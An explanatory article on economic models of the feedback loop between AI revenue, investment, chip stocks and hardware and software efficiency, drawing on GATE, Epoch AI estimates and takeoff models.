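# Models of the feedback between AI investment, compute growth and revenue

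## What is the loop between AI revenue, investment and compute?

AI companies sell access to models, and building and running those models takes enormous amounts of computing hardware. Revenue pays for hardware, the hardware makes better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. You and Bye (2026) describe this loop in *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's inputs and finances. Since 2023, economists and forecasters have built formal models of the loop, using equations to trace how spending on chips now changes what AI can do and earn later. Some of these formal models cover a whole economy, and others follow a single leading company.

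Compute is the computing power used for AI. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Analysts also measure compute by the number of standard-type chips or the electricity they draw.

### Once round the loop

Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, which in AI means chips, the buildings that house them and the equipment that powers them. Five American firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) do most of this spending. Using the firms' filings and forecasts, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the five firms' combined capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and will be $755 billion in 2026. These totals include some warehouses and offices. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of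 AI models, rent much of their capacity from firms like these. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's current sales can cover its current costs, but only expected revenue can justify its compute commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year) had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so the commitments equal about twelve years of sales at that pace. Investors, who had put in $141 billion by then, were betting on the same expected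 revenue.

The money then buys chips. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the whole loop that Epoch AI published in 2025, starts from the price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. One H100 costs about $30,000 in the model and performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so hardware efficiency, the computing power that one dollar of new hardware buys, is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year. This figure is a little too high because it leaves out the cooling, networking and power lines that a large data center also needs. The H100 has since become a unit of computing power, and any AI chip can be expressed as a number of H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's hardware stock, meaning all the AI chips in working order, was around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

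A model's capability depends on algorithms as well as chips. Researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with less computation, and software efficiency measures how much they have reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability. *GATE* cites studies in which that requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its chips while its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

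Companies use training compute to produce the models they release or deploy, experimental compute for research runs that do not directly produce such a model, and inference compute to run finished models for customers or their own staff. Training with more effective compute gives more capable models, consistently enough that modelers rely on the relationship. Capability is hard to measure, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) discuss two possible measures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and consider both flawed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, while the time horizon from the evaluation group METR rates a model by how long humans take to do the hardest tasks it can manage.

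AI companies turn capability into revenue through subscriptions, usage fees and, lately, advertising, which completes the loop. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), calls the loop a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. OpenAI's compute, measured by power draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. This pattern is consistent with the loop, but it would also appear if compute did nothing for sales and OpenAI just spent what it earned. Friar believes that more compute would have brought customers in faster. Three yearly figures are not enough to establish this, and Friar has an obvious interest in the answer.

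### Stocks, flows and elasticities

The models sort their quantities into stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the 20 million H100-equivalents. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the chips that companies buy in a year. A stock changes only through the flows into and out of it. Confusing the two makes the loop look faster than it is. Suppose companies have 20 million chips, none retire, and yearly purchases double from 10 million to 20 million. At the end of the year the stock is 40 million instead of 30 million, so doubling the spending makes the stock only a third larger than it would have been. Knowledge is also a stock. Software efficiency, for example, is the accumulated result of past research, and this year's discoveries are the flow that adds to it.

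A production function gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. Wachter and Wachter use the most common textbook form, Y = z^(1−α) × K^α, where Y is a sector's output, K its capital and z its productivity. They set α to one third, so a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by about a third of a percent, and doubling capital raises it by only 26 percent.

The exponent α is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. It is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Elasticities are useful for studying loops because they multiply along a chain. To use invented numbers, if 1 percent more compute brought 0.8 percent more revenue, and 1 percent more revenue brought 1 percent more spending on chips, then 1 percent more compute would lead to 0.8 percent more spending on chips. Cunningham and colleagues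 draw their models as diagrams with an elasticity on every arrow. They measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities around it, and they use these products to test for self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth that keeps speeding up while all outside inputs stay constant.

### Output as GDP, output as one company's revenue

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can stand for either the gross domestic product of an economy or the revenue of a single AI firm, and that the equations work either way. The two readings differ greatly, though, because the loop can drive rapid growth at one firm for years while GDP barely changes.

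AI companies' revenue can grow quickly without much growth in GDP, partly because their sales are a small share of the world economy. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around one-thousandth of the world economy. If those sales tripled, AI companies would have three times as much revenue to spend on chips, but the added sales would still equal only a few thousandths of world output. GDP could rise by more than that if customers use AI to produce far more than they pay for it, or by less if they cut other purchases to afford it. The companies could buy the chips in either case.

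Unlike a whole economy, a small buyer can also buy more chips without driving up their price, and it can take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI finds that the frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore grow for a few more years by raising their share, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. *GATE* models the same limit by making the cost of a unit of compute rise as worldwide purchases grow. The company reading is therefore a good approximation while a firm is small relative to its suppliers, but it becomes less accurate each year that the firm triples.

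In US data, the two readings have begun to overlap on the spending side. Wachter and Wachter put the capital expenditure of the five big firms at 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022, 1.2 percent in 2025 and a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. The ratio is rough because the firms also build abroad. Data center construction counts toward GDP even if the data centers are never used profitably, so these percentages are not evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

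### Solow and Jones

Nearly all of these models build on two older ones. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, people save part of output, the savings become machines, some machines wear out, and each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Growth from accumulation alone therefore eventually stops, and lasting growth requires better technology, which Solow took as given. In 1995 Charles Jones made technological progress part of the model. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, the yearly improvement in algorithms is L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research labor, A is the efficiency that algorithms have already reached, λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of L^λ / A^β. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady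 growth requires an ever larger research force. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) combines the two models and reaches the usual result, that population growth ultimately sets the long-run growth rate, while saving and research intensity mainly determine the level of output. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. AI changes this result if chips can do research, because the research force then accumulates out of savings, like Solow's machines, and no longer depends on how many people are born.

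### What the models determine and what they take as given

A quantity is endogenous if the model's own equations determine it, and exogenous if the modeler enters it from outside. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated the AI Futures Model in 2026 with a formula that gives the leading developer's revenue as an exponential function of the capability index. Software progress in the model is endogenous, since AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Compute is exogenous because it follows a series of numbers that the forecasters entered in advance. One of them remarks that the series dates from the previous December, and that expectations for capital expenditure have risen since. If investment were endogenous, a year of strong sales would have raised the compute path automatically, without the forecasters having to enter new numbers.

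Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examines how long AI would take to get from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the report's equations, which combine Ajeya Cotra's framework for forecasting advanced AI with earlier economic models of automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general theory. It has a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research.

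| Model | Output means | Investment in compute | Better algorithms | Output or revenue | Fed in from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy | GDP | Partly endogenous: grows with output, but AI's share follows preset growth rates | Endogenous | Endogenous | Growth of AI's share of spending |
| *GATE* | GDP | Endogenous | Endogenous, as is hardware efficiency | Endogenous | Compute needed to automate all tasks |
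| AI Futures Project | Leading developer's revenue | Exogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Compute and human labor over time |
| Davidson and colleagues | GDP | Endogenous | Endogenous | Endogenous | Degree of automation, in the simulation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GDP or one firm's revenue | Endogenous only in the extended version | Endogenous | Endogenous in the extended version | Human research labor; compute in the basic versions |
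| Wachter and Wachter | GDP | Endogenous | Absent; AI productivity moves in jumps | Endogenous | Size and probability of the jumps; required returns |

The gaps in the table limit what can be learned about the loop from each model. In Wachter and Wachter's model, firms respond to a jump in AI productivity by investing more, but that investment does not help cause the next jump. This suits their purpose, which is to work backwards from observed spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as an indicator, estimating how much a developer would be earning by the time AI could replace its human programmers, but in its model that revenue does not pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe the full loop mathematically but estimate only the part that runs through algorithms, on the grounds that the larger economic loops will be slower, so their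 estimate is of little use for understanding investment. *GATE* is the most complete of the six, and Epoch AI warns users of its online version to read the results as conditional forecasts, good for the general shape of events and much less reliable for quantities.

Even in the complete models, money is easier to raise than it is in reality. In *GATE*, a hypothetical planner chooses investment to maximize the value of all present and future consumption, and never has to persuade a lender. Wachter and Wachter assume that financing adjusts without friction. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, the flow of new compute rises one for one with output. A real developer with $800 billion of commitments has to make payments on particular dates, using money from customers or from investors and lenders who still expect the customers to come.

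## How do the models represent the stock of AI hardware?

Spending on chips takes time to become computing power because factories have to make the chips and builders have to house them. Some chips also fail every year. A model of the feedback loop therefore needs a rule that links spending to the hardware stock. *GATE* has the most detailed rule, which combines an equation for the stock with three frictions that slow its growth.

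### The stock equation

The stock, Q, is the number of floating-point operations that all working AI chips could perform in a year. In yearly steps, the rule is:

Q(next year) = Q(this year) − δ × Q(this year) + I × H

Here δ is the share of the stock that drops out in a year, I is spending on chips, and H is hardware efficiency, which rises as chip designs improve but affects only new purchases. Suppose the stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents, 30 percent of them drop out during the year, and $600 billion is spent on new ones at $30,000 each. The stock loses 6 million, gains 20 million, and ends the year at 34 million.

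*GATE* uses a continuous version of this equation, in which chips arrive and fail at every moment. If the stock grows at a continuous rate g, buyers must add chips at a rate of g + δ times the stock per year, and the share of purchases that only replaces failed chips is δ / (δ + g). If the stock multiplies by 3.3 each year, g is ln 3.3, or about 1.19, and with δ at 0.3, replacement takes about 20 percent of purchases. If the stock multiplies by only 1.2 each year, g is about 0.18 and replacement takes 62 percent. In the yearly version, the shares are 12 percent and 60 percent. The gap is larger when growth is fast because most chips are then less than a year old, and the yearly version assumes that no chip fails in the year it is bought.

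Depreciation is therefore a small cost during a boom and the main cost after it. The equation also implies that compute keeps growing for years after spending levels off. If the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year and buyers then hold purchases at their current rate, with no improvement in the chips, the stock still doubles over the next year. It then climbs toward five times its size when purchases leveled off, at which point new chips only replace those that go out of service.

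### Adjustment costs

Expanding a stock quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, and economists call the difference an adjustment cost. In *GATE*, total spending on compute is larger than the I in the stock equation:

total spending = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1]

The term I × H / Q is the new computing power as a share of the existing stock. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and a, measured in years, sets how soon the increase becomes significant. The defaults are χ = 4 and a = 2. For very small additions, the formula reduces to the list price. Adding 10 percent of the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the list price, 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and 100 percent costs 10 times. For ordinary machines and buildings, the model's costs rise only with the square of the expansion. Because computing costs rise with the fourth power, the model's planner saves money by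 spreading purchases over many years.

The two-year default for *a* is based on how long semiconductor factories take to build. A study of 635 projects between 1990 and 2020 found that construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, before production began. The exponent has weaker support. *GATE* argues that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital, and sets the exponent to 4 from a range of 3 to 5.

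These defaults fit the recent boom badly. Growth of 3.3 times a year requires additions of about 150 percent of the stock, and at that rate the formula sets the price of hardware at 21 times the list price. Actual prices have risen far less. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026, when supply was tight. One reason for the mismatch is that the list price of $30,000 for an H100 already included a scarcity premium, and the formula adds another.

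*GATE* can still produce realistic growth because it starts with very little hardware. At the start of 2025, it has 10²⁸ FLOP per year available for running AI systems and $200 billion of yearly spending on compute. If those 10²⁸ FLOP are the whole stock, the formula gives growth of about 2.7 times a year, close to the real stock's tripling in 2025. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had nearly 7 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, twenty times as much. From that starting point, $200 billion produces growth of only 7 percent, and even the $381 billion that the five big American firms spent in 2025 produces only about 23 percent. A model with the corrected starting stock would therefore also need lower adjustment costs to match the real growth.

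### The heat limit

Chips turn electricity into heat, and the Earth can shed only so much extra heat without warming. *GATE* therefore limits how much of the stock is usable:

usable compute = Q / (1 + Q / C)

The limit C is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year by default. Nearly all of Q is usable while Q is small, and half of it is usable when Q equals C. Usable compute cannot exceed C, however many chips are added. The developers calculated C by multiplying two rough figures: the best energy efficiency that present chip technology could ever reach and 1 percent of the energy that the Earth gives off in a year.

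This limit does not affect the next few years. Twenty million H100-equivalents perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, and even if the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need about 16 years to reach C. The lowest value users can choose is based on AI getting no more energy than humanity uses today, and at that rate the stock would reach it in about 10 years. The default is also generous, because it is based on chips thousands of times more efficient than the H100. A stock of H100s would reach the maximum permitted heat output at about 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP per year.

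### Counting the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate sales from company accounts. The main source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides reported revenue among chip types. For Google, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips. The evidence for Amazon and Huawei is thinner.

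The researchers then convert each chip to H100-equivalents based on its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100s. Most of the 90 percent intervals on these estimates span a factor of two.

The estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents counts all chips sold by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Chips spend weeks or months in transit, storage and installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if this delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

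The count also doesn't subtract retired chips. If chips are retired at a rate of 30 percent a year while the stock grows 3.3 times a year, about 80 percent of all the computing power ever sold is still in service. The error from ignoring retirements is then smaller than the uncertainty in the sales figures. If growth slowed to a steady 1.2 times a year, only 38 percent would still be in service, and cumulative sales would be a poor measure of the stock.

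In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October 2026, it estimated the flow, finding that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023.

When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later, which is why the stock could triple in 2025 while yearly sales grew 2.7 times. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times that, the cumulative total will be near 53 million at the end of 2026, about 2.7 times the total a year earlier.

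Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Google's supply was still rising steeply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

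Peak operations per second are also an imperfect measure of what the stock can do, because they leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Both matter when a model is serving users. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The Q in *GATE* has the same weakness because it counts only operations.

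### How fast do chips depreciate?

The 30 percent rate in *GATE* is based on physical failures in one machine. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran 18,688 graphics chips from 2012 to 2019, and they lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That implies a failure rate of about 36 percent a year, which *GATE* rounds down to 30. Replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years. Titan's chips were a decade older than the H100, so they are weak evidence about 2026 hardware. Epoch AI thinks that many AI chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

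The developers also justify the rate by obsolescence, but obsolescence doesn't lower Q by itself. A better chip on the market lowers an old chip's value, but the old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new. Q falls only if the owner switches the old chip off, which an owner with limited electricity may do because newer chips perform more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's B200 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which is four years older.

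One way to measure obsolescence is by how long developers keep training frontier models on a chip. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Those chips can still run models for users or train smaller ones afterwards, so 3.9 years is a lower bound on a chip's useful life.

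Rental prices show how much value a chip has lost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that a one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. It also cites a survey that put the price at $1.30 by August 2025, apparently on three-year contracts. The fall from 2023 to 2025 is about a third per year, close to the rate in *GATE*, although longer contracts are cheaper, which exaggerates the fall.

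Rental prices then rose in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Most of the chips in Colossus 1 are from the H100's generation, so a leading lab was competing for chips of that generation four years after the H100's release. A constant δ cannot represent how obsolescence depends on supply as well as chip design.

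Accountants use a third measure, which spreads a chip's purchase price over the years its owner expects to use it. The number of years affects reported profit but not how many chips work. Epoch AI assumes six years when it reconstructs the accounts for Colossus 1, which cost $6 billion in 2024, so the charge is $1 billion a year. At a loss rate of 30 percent a year, the first year's loss would be $1.8 billion, and 34 percent would be left after three years, when the accounts would still show half of the purchase price. After six years the accounts would show nothing, but about 12 percent of the chips would still be running.

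The rate δ in the stock equation should be the share of chips that owners actually retire each year. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this share is below 30 percent while chips are scarce. A lower rate would make little difference during the boom, when replacement is a small part of purchases, but a large difference afterwards. If purchases are constant, the stock settles at 1/δ years of purchases, which is 3.3 years at a rate of 30 percent and 6 years if chips last six years on average.

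### How one lab can outgrow the industry

A lab's compute is the world stock multiplied by the lab's share. If the stock triples in a year and the lab's compute quadruples, its share grows by a third. All the leading labs appear to have gained share in 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute in H100-equivalents, and its share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide at the end of the year.

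| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× | 6% |
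| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× | 4% |

These growth rates are less certain than the totals for 2025. OpenAI's figures come from the power capacity it has disclosed. When Epoch AI instead estimated OpenAI's compute from reported spending, it got nearly the same number for 2025 but 506,000 for 2024. Growth would then be 3.2-fold, hardly faster than the industry's. Anthropic's figure for 2025 relies on a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors. The numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and products such as ad recommendations.

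Even so, the five labs had room to expand, because together they held about 38 percent of the running stock. Cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers used most of the rest. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it out. A lab with fast-growing revenue can outbid other customers, including other labs. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI lost, so the world stock did not change.

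No lab can increase its compute faster than the world stock grows for long, because its share cannot exceed 100 percent. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. If all five labs grew that fast from a combined 38 percent, they would hold all of the world's compute in a little over three years. After that, their combined compute could grow only as fast as the world stock.

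That would be a slowdown unless chip production accelerated. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, and a dollar has bought about 30 percent more computing power each year. Together, these trends give growth of about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain growth of 4 times a year once the spare share is gone. It therefore ties further scaling to an economic transformation. Even without one, it does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because constant spending would still enlarge the stock for years, as the stock equation implies.

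### Memory, power and construction

More spending produces more compute only if suppliers can expand, and the slowest to expand limit the growth. In 2025 the slowest were the makers of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Factories could have made more processors, according to a March 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Memory rose from 52 percent of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Scarcity could explain the rise, but so could larger amounts of memory per chip.

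The AI industry has also been taking memory from other industries. Memory makers also supply the phone, car and game console industries, and Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those markets in 2025. This source of growth is limited, as is a lab's growing share of chips. Further back in the supply chain, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that print them.

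Power needs rise in step with spending. Chips' energy use and cost per operation fall at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much electricity as before. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that construction cost, $1 trillion of yearly spending would add about 26 gigawatts a year. By late 2025, AI data centers had a total capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

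Building costs also show how far the list price of a chip understates the cost of compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with the $30,000 chip price in *GATE*. At that cost, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per year instead of 10¹⁸.

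Electricity has so far not stopped the expansion. Ho and colleagues (2025) argue that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Chip sales offer some indirect support. Customers may stockpile chips for a few months, but they would order fewer if they could not install them, so Epoch AI takes strong sales as a sign that no severe shortage of power or buildings held back installation in the recent past. This reasoning would miss a shortage that had just begun.

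Construction has caused shorter delays. In early 2025 overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months. In May 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Data centers can also grow quickly once a site exists. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and had another 100,000 running by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years, several times as long as Colossus 1 took to double its chip count.

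## How do the models represent gains in hardware and software efficiency?

Hardware and software efficiency both improve, so AI companies gain effective compute even in a year when they buy no more chips than the year before. *GATE* has a separate equation for each type of efficiency. Both equations follow the Jones model, with research spending in place of research labor.

### Two laws of motion

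The equations are:

growth rate of H = θ_H × R_H^(λ_H) × H^(−φ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × R_S^(λ_S) × S^(−φ_S)

H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year per dollar. S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025, so it begins at 1, and a value of 2 means that the same result takes half as many operations. R is yearly spending on research.

The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps. At the default of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 10 percent, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 5 percent for hardware and by 20 percent for software. The developers choose the constant θ, which has no independent meaning, so that the equations reproduce the growth rates they assume for early 2025.

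| Default in *GATE* | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending per year | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Initial growth rate (continuous) | 27.5% | 70% |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| θ | 0.192 | 0.031 |

Over a full year, these growth rates raise hardware efficiency by 32 percent and double software efficiency.

The evidence for λ comes from Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records. Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that its exponent for human labor was about 0.4. *GATE* multiplies this by 0.35, its estimate of how strongly research labor responds to research spending, and uses the result for both chips and AI algorithms. The spending figures are also rough. *GATE* extrapolates the hardware figure from Intel's $17.5 billion to about 100 firms. The software figure is $5 billion, based on 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and leaves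 out the cost of computing for experiments. Adjusting θ hides such errors at the start of a simulation, but they matter later. If the true software budget is already $50 billion, another $50 billion doubles it, but the model would count an elevenfold increase.

With these defaults, software progress slows unless budgets grow very quickly. For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, spending has to grow φ/λ times as fast as efficiency. That means spending 16 percent more each year on hardware and five times more each year on software. If the software budget stayed constant, efficiency would rise about tenfold in five years, compared with 33-fold if it kept growing at its initial rate.

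The equations also keep λ constant however large the research effort becomes. With λ at 0.14, a thousandfold increase in effort always makes progress 2.6 times faster. Phil Trammell disputes this kind of assumption in a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, arguing that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may hit a limit set by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

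### From efficiency to effective compute

Better software improves every chip already installed, because companies can run new algorithms on old hardware. Better chip designs improve only the chips that companies have yet to buy. The law for effective compute follows from this difference. Writing effective compute, C, as the hardware stock Q times S, and substituting the stock equation for the change in Q, gives:

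change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

The three terms are the software gain on the whole stock, the loss from chips that leave the stock, and the new chips, valued at current hardware and software efficiency. The law holds as long as the stock is far below the heat limit.

Suppose that, over one year, the earlier stock of 20 million H100-equivalents loses 6 million, companies spend $600 billion on new chips, hardware efficiency rises 30 percent, and software efficiency doubles. Without the hardware gain, the money would have bought 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, but it now buys 26 million. The physical stock therefore ends the year at 40 million. With the software gain, effective compute is equivalent to 80 million H100s running the old software, four times the starting amount.

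With no efficiency gains, the stock would have ended the year at 34 million. Doubling only software efficiency would have raised that to 68 million, and doubling only hardware efficiency to 54 million, because the 14 million surviving old chips would not have improved. The difference shrinks as owners replace old chips, and it is smaller in a boom, when most chips are new. If companies stopped buying chips, hardware progress would add nothing, but software progress would still raise the value of the remaining chips.

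*GATE* simplifies by applying the same S to training and inference. Most estimates of software progress measure the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Methods that reduce the compute needed to run a trained model are a separate kind of progress and could advance at a different rate.

### Ceilings

Without limits, the equations would let efficiency grow forever. *GATE* therefore multiplies each growth rate by the share of the possible improvement that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale:

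(log maximum − log current level) / (log maximum − log starting level)

The factor starts at 1 and falls toward 0. For hardware, the default maximum is 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level. After a 316-fold improvement, which is halfway to the maximum on a log scale, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be. For software, one table gives a maximum of 10,000 times the starting efficiency, but the accompanying explanation gives 100,000. With the lower maximum, the first doubling of software efficiency cuts growth by 7 percent, in addition to the 20 percent cut from φ.

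The hardware ceiling assumes the best energy efficiency that present chip technology could reach, electricity at a cent per kilowatt-hour, and a ten-year chip life. This is generous because it combines very cheap power with the best possible chips. The ceiling also counts 4-bit operations, which need much less energy than the 16-bit operations used for the H100's starting figure. With 16-bit operations throughout, the ceiling would be about 10²².

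Estimates of the software ceiling vary even more. One argument in *GATE* compares the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain performs in 30 years with an estimated 10³⁶ FLOP to train an AI system of human generality, which leaves room for a trillionfold improvement. Another is only that software improved about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014 and could plausibly do so again. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from a factor of 50 to a factor of 100 million. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation of automated AI research by the research group Forethought, software has room to improve by a factor of between a million and 10¹⁶ after AI takes over the research.

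Whether the ceiling matters soon depends on how fast efficiency is improving now. A 10,000-fold improvement takes 13 years if efficiency doubles every year, but four if it rises tenfold every year. At the faster rate, a simulation that starts in 2025 would be close to the default ceiling by 2029.

### Computing power per dollar

Estimates of hardware progress agree fairly well. *GATE* uses 32 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of about 30 percent. The traditional form of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give 41 percent. At 30 percent, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles in about 2.6 years and rises tenfold in about nine.

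These trends describe list prices and peak speeds over many years, so the price a company pays in a particular year can move the other way. In early 2026, for example, rental prices rose, and customers got less compute for their money even though chip designs had improved. In *GATE*, H can never fall, so such a price increase has to appear as an adjustment cost.

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. This figure reflects more than H, because the price of AI services also falls when a model needs less computation to do the same work, or when sellers accept lower margins. A modeler who used it for H and then added software progress separately would count the software gains twice.

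### How fast is software improving?

Software efficiency is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually collect data on released models and estimate how much of the improvement in capability training compute can explain. They attribute the rest to software, which here includes better training data and algorithms.

The best-known estimate is from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published language models. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 3 a year. Their estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Reasoning models appeared only after the period they studied.

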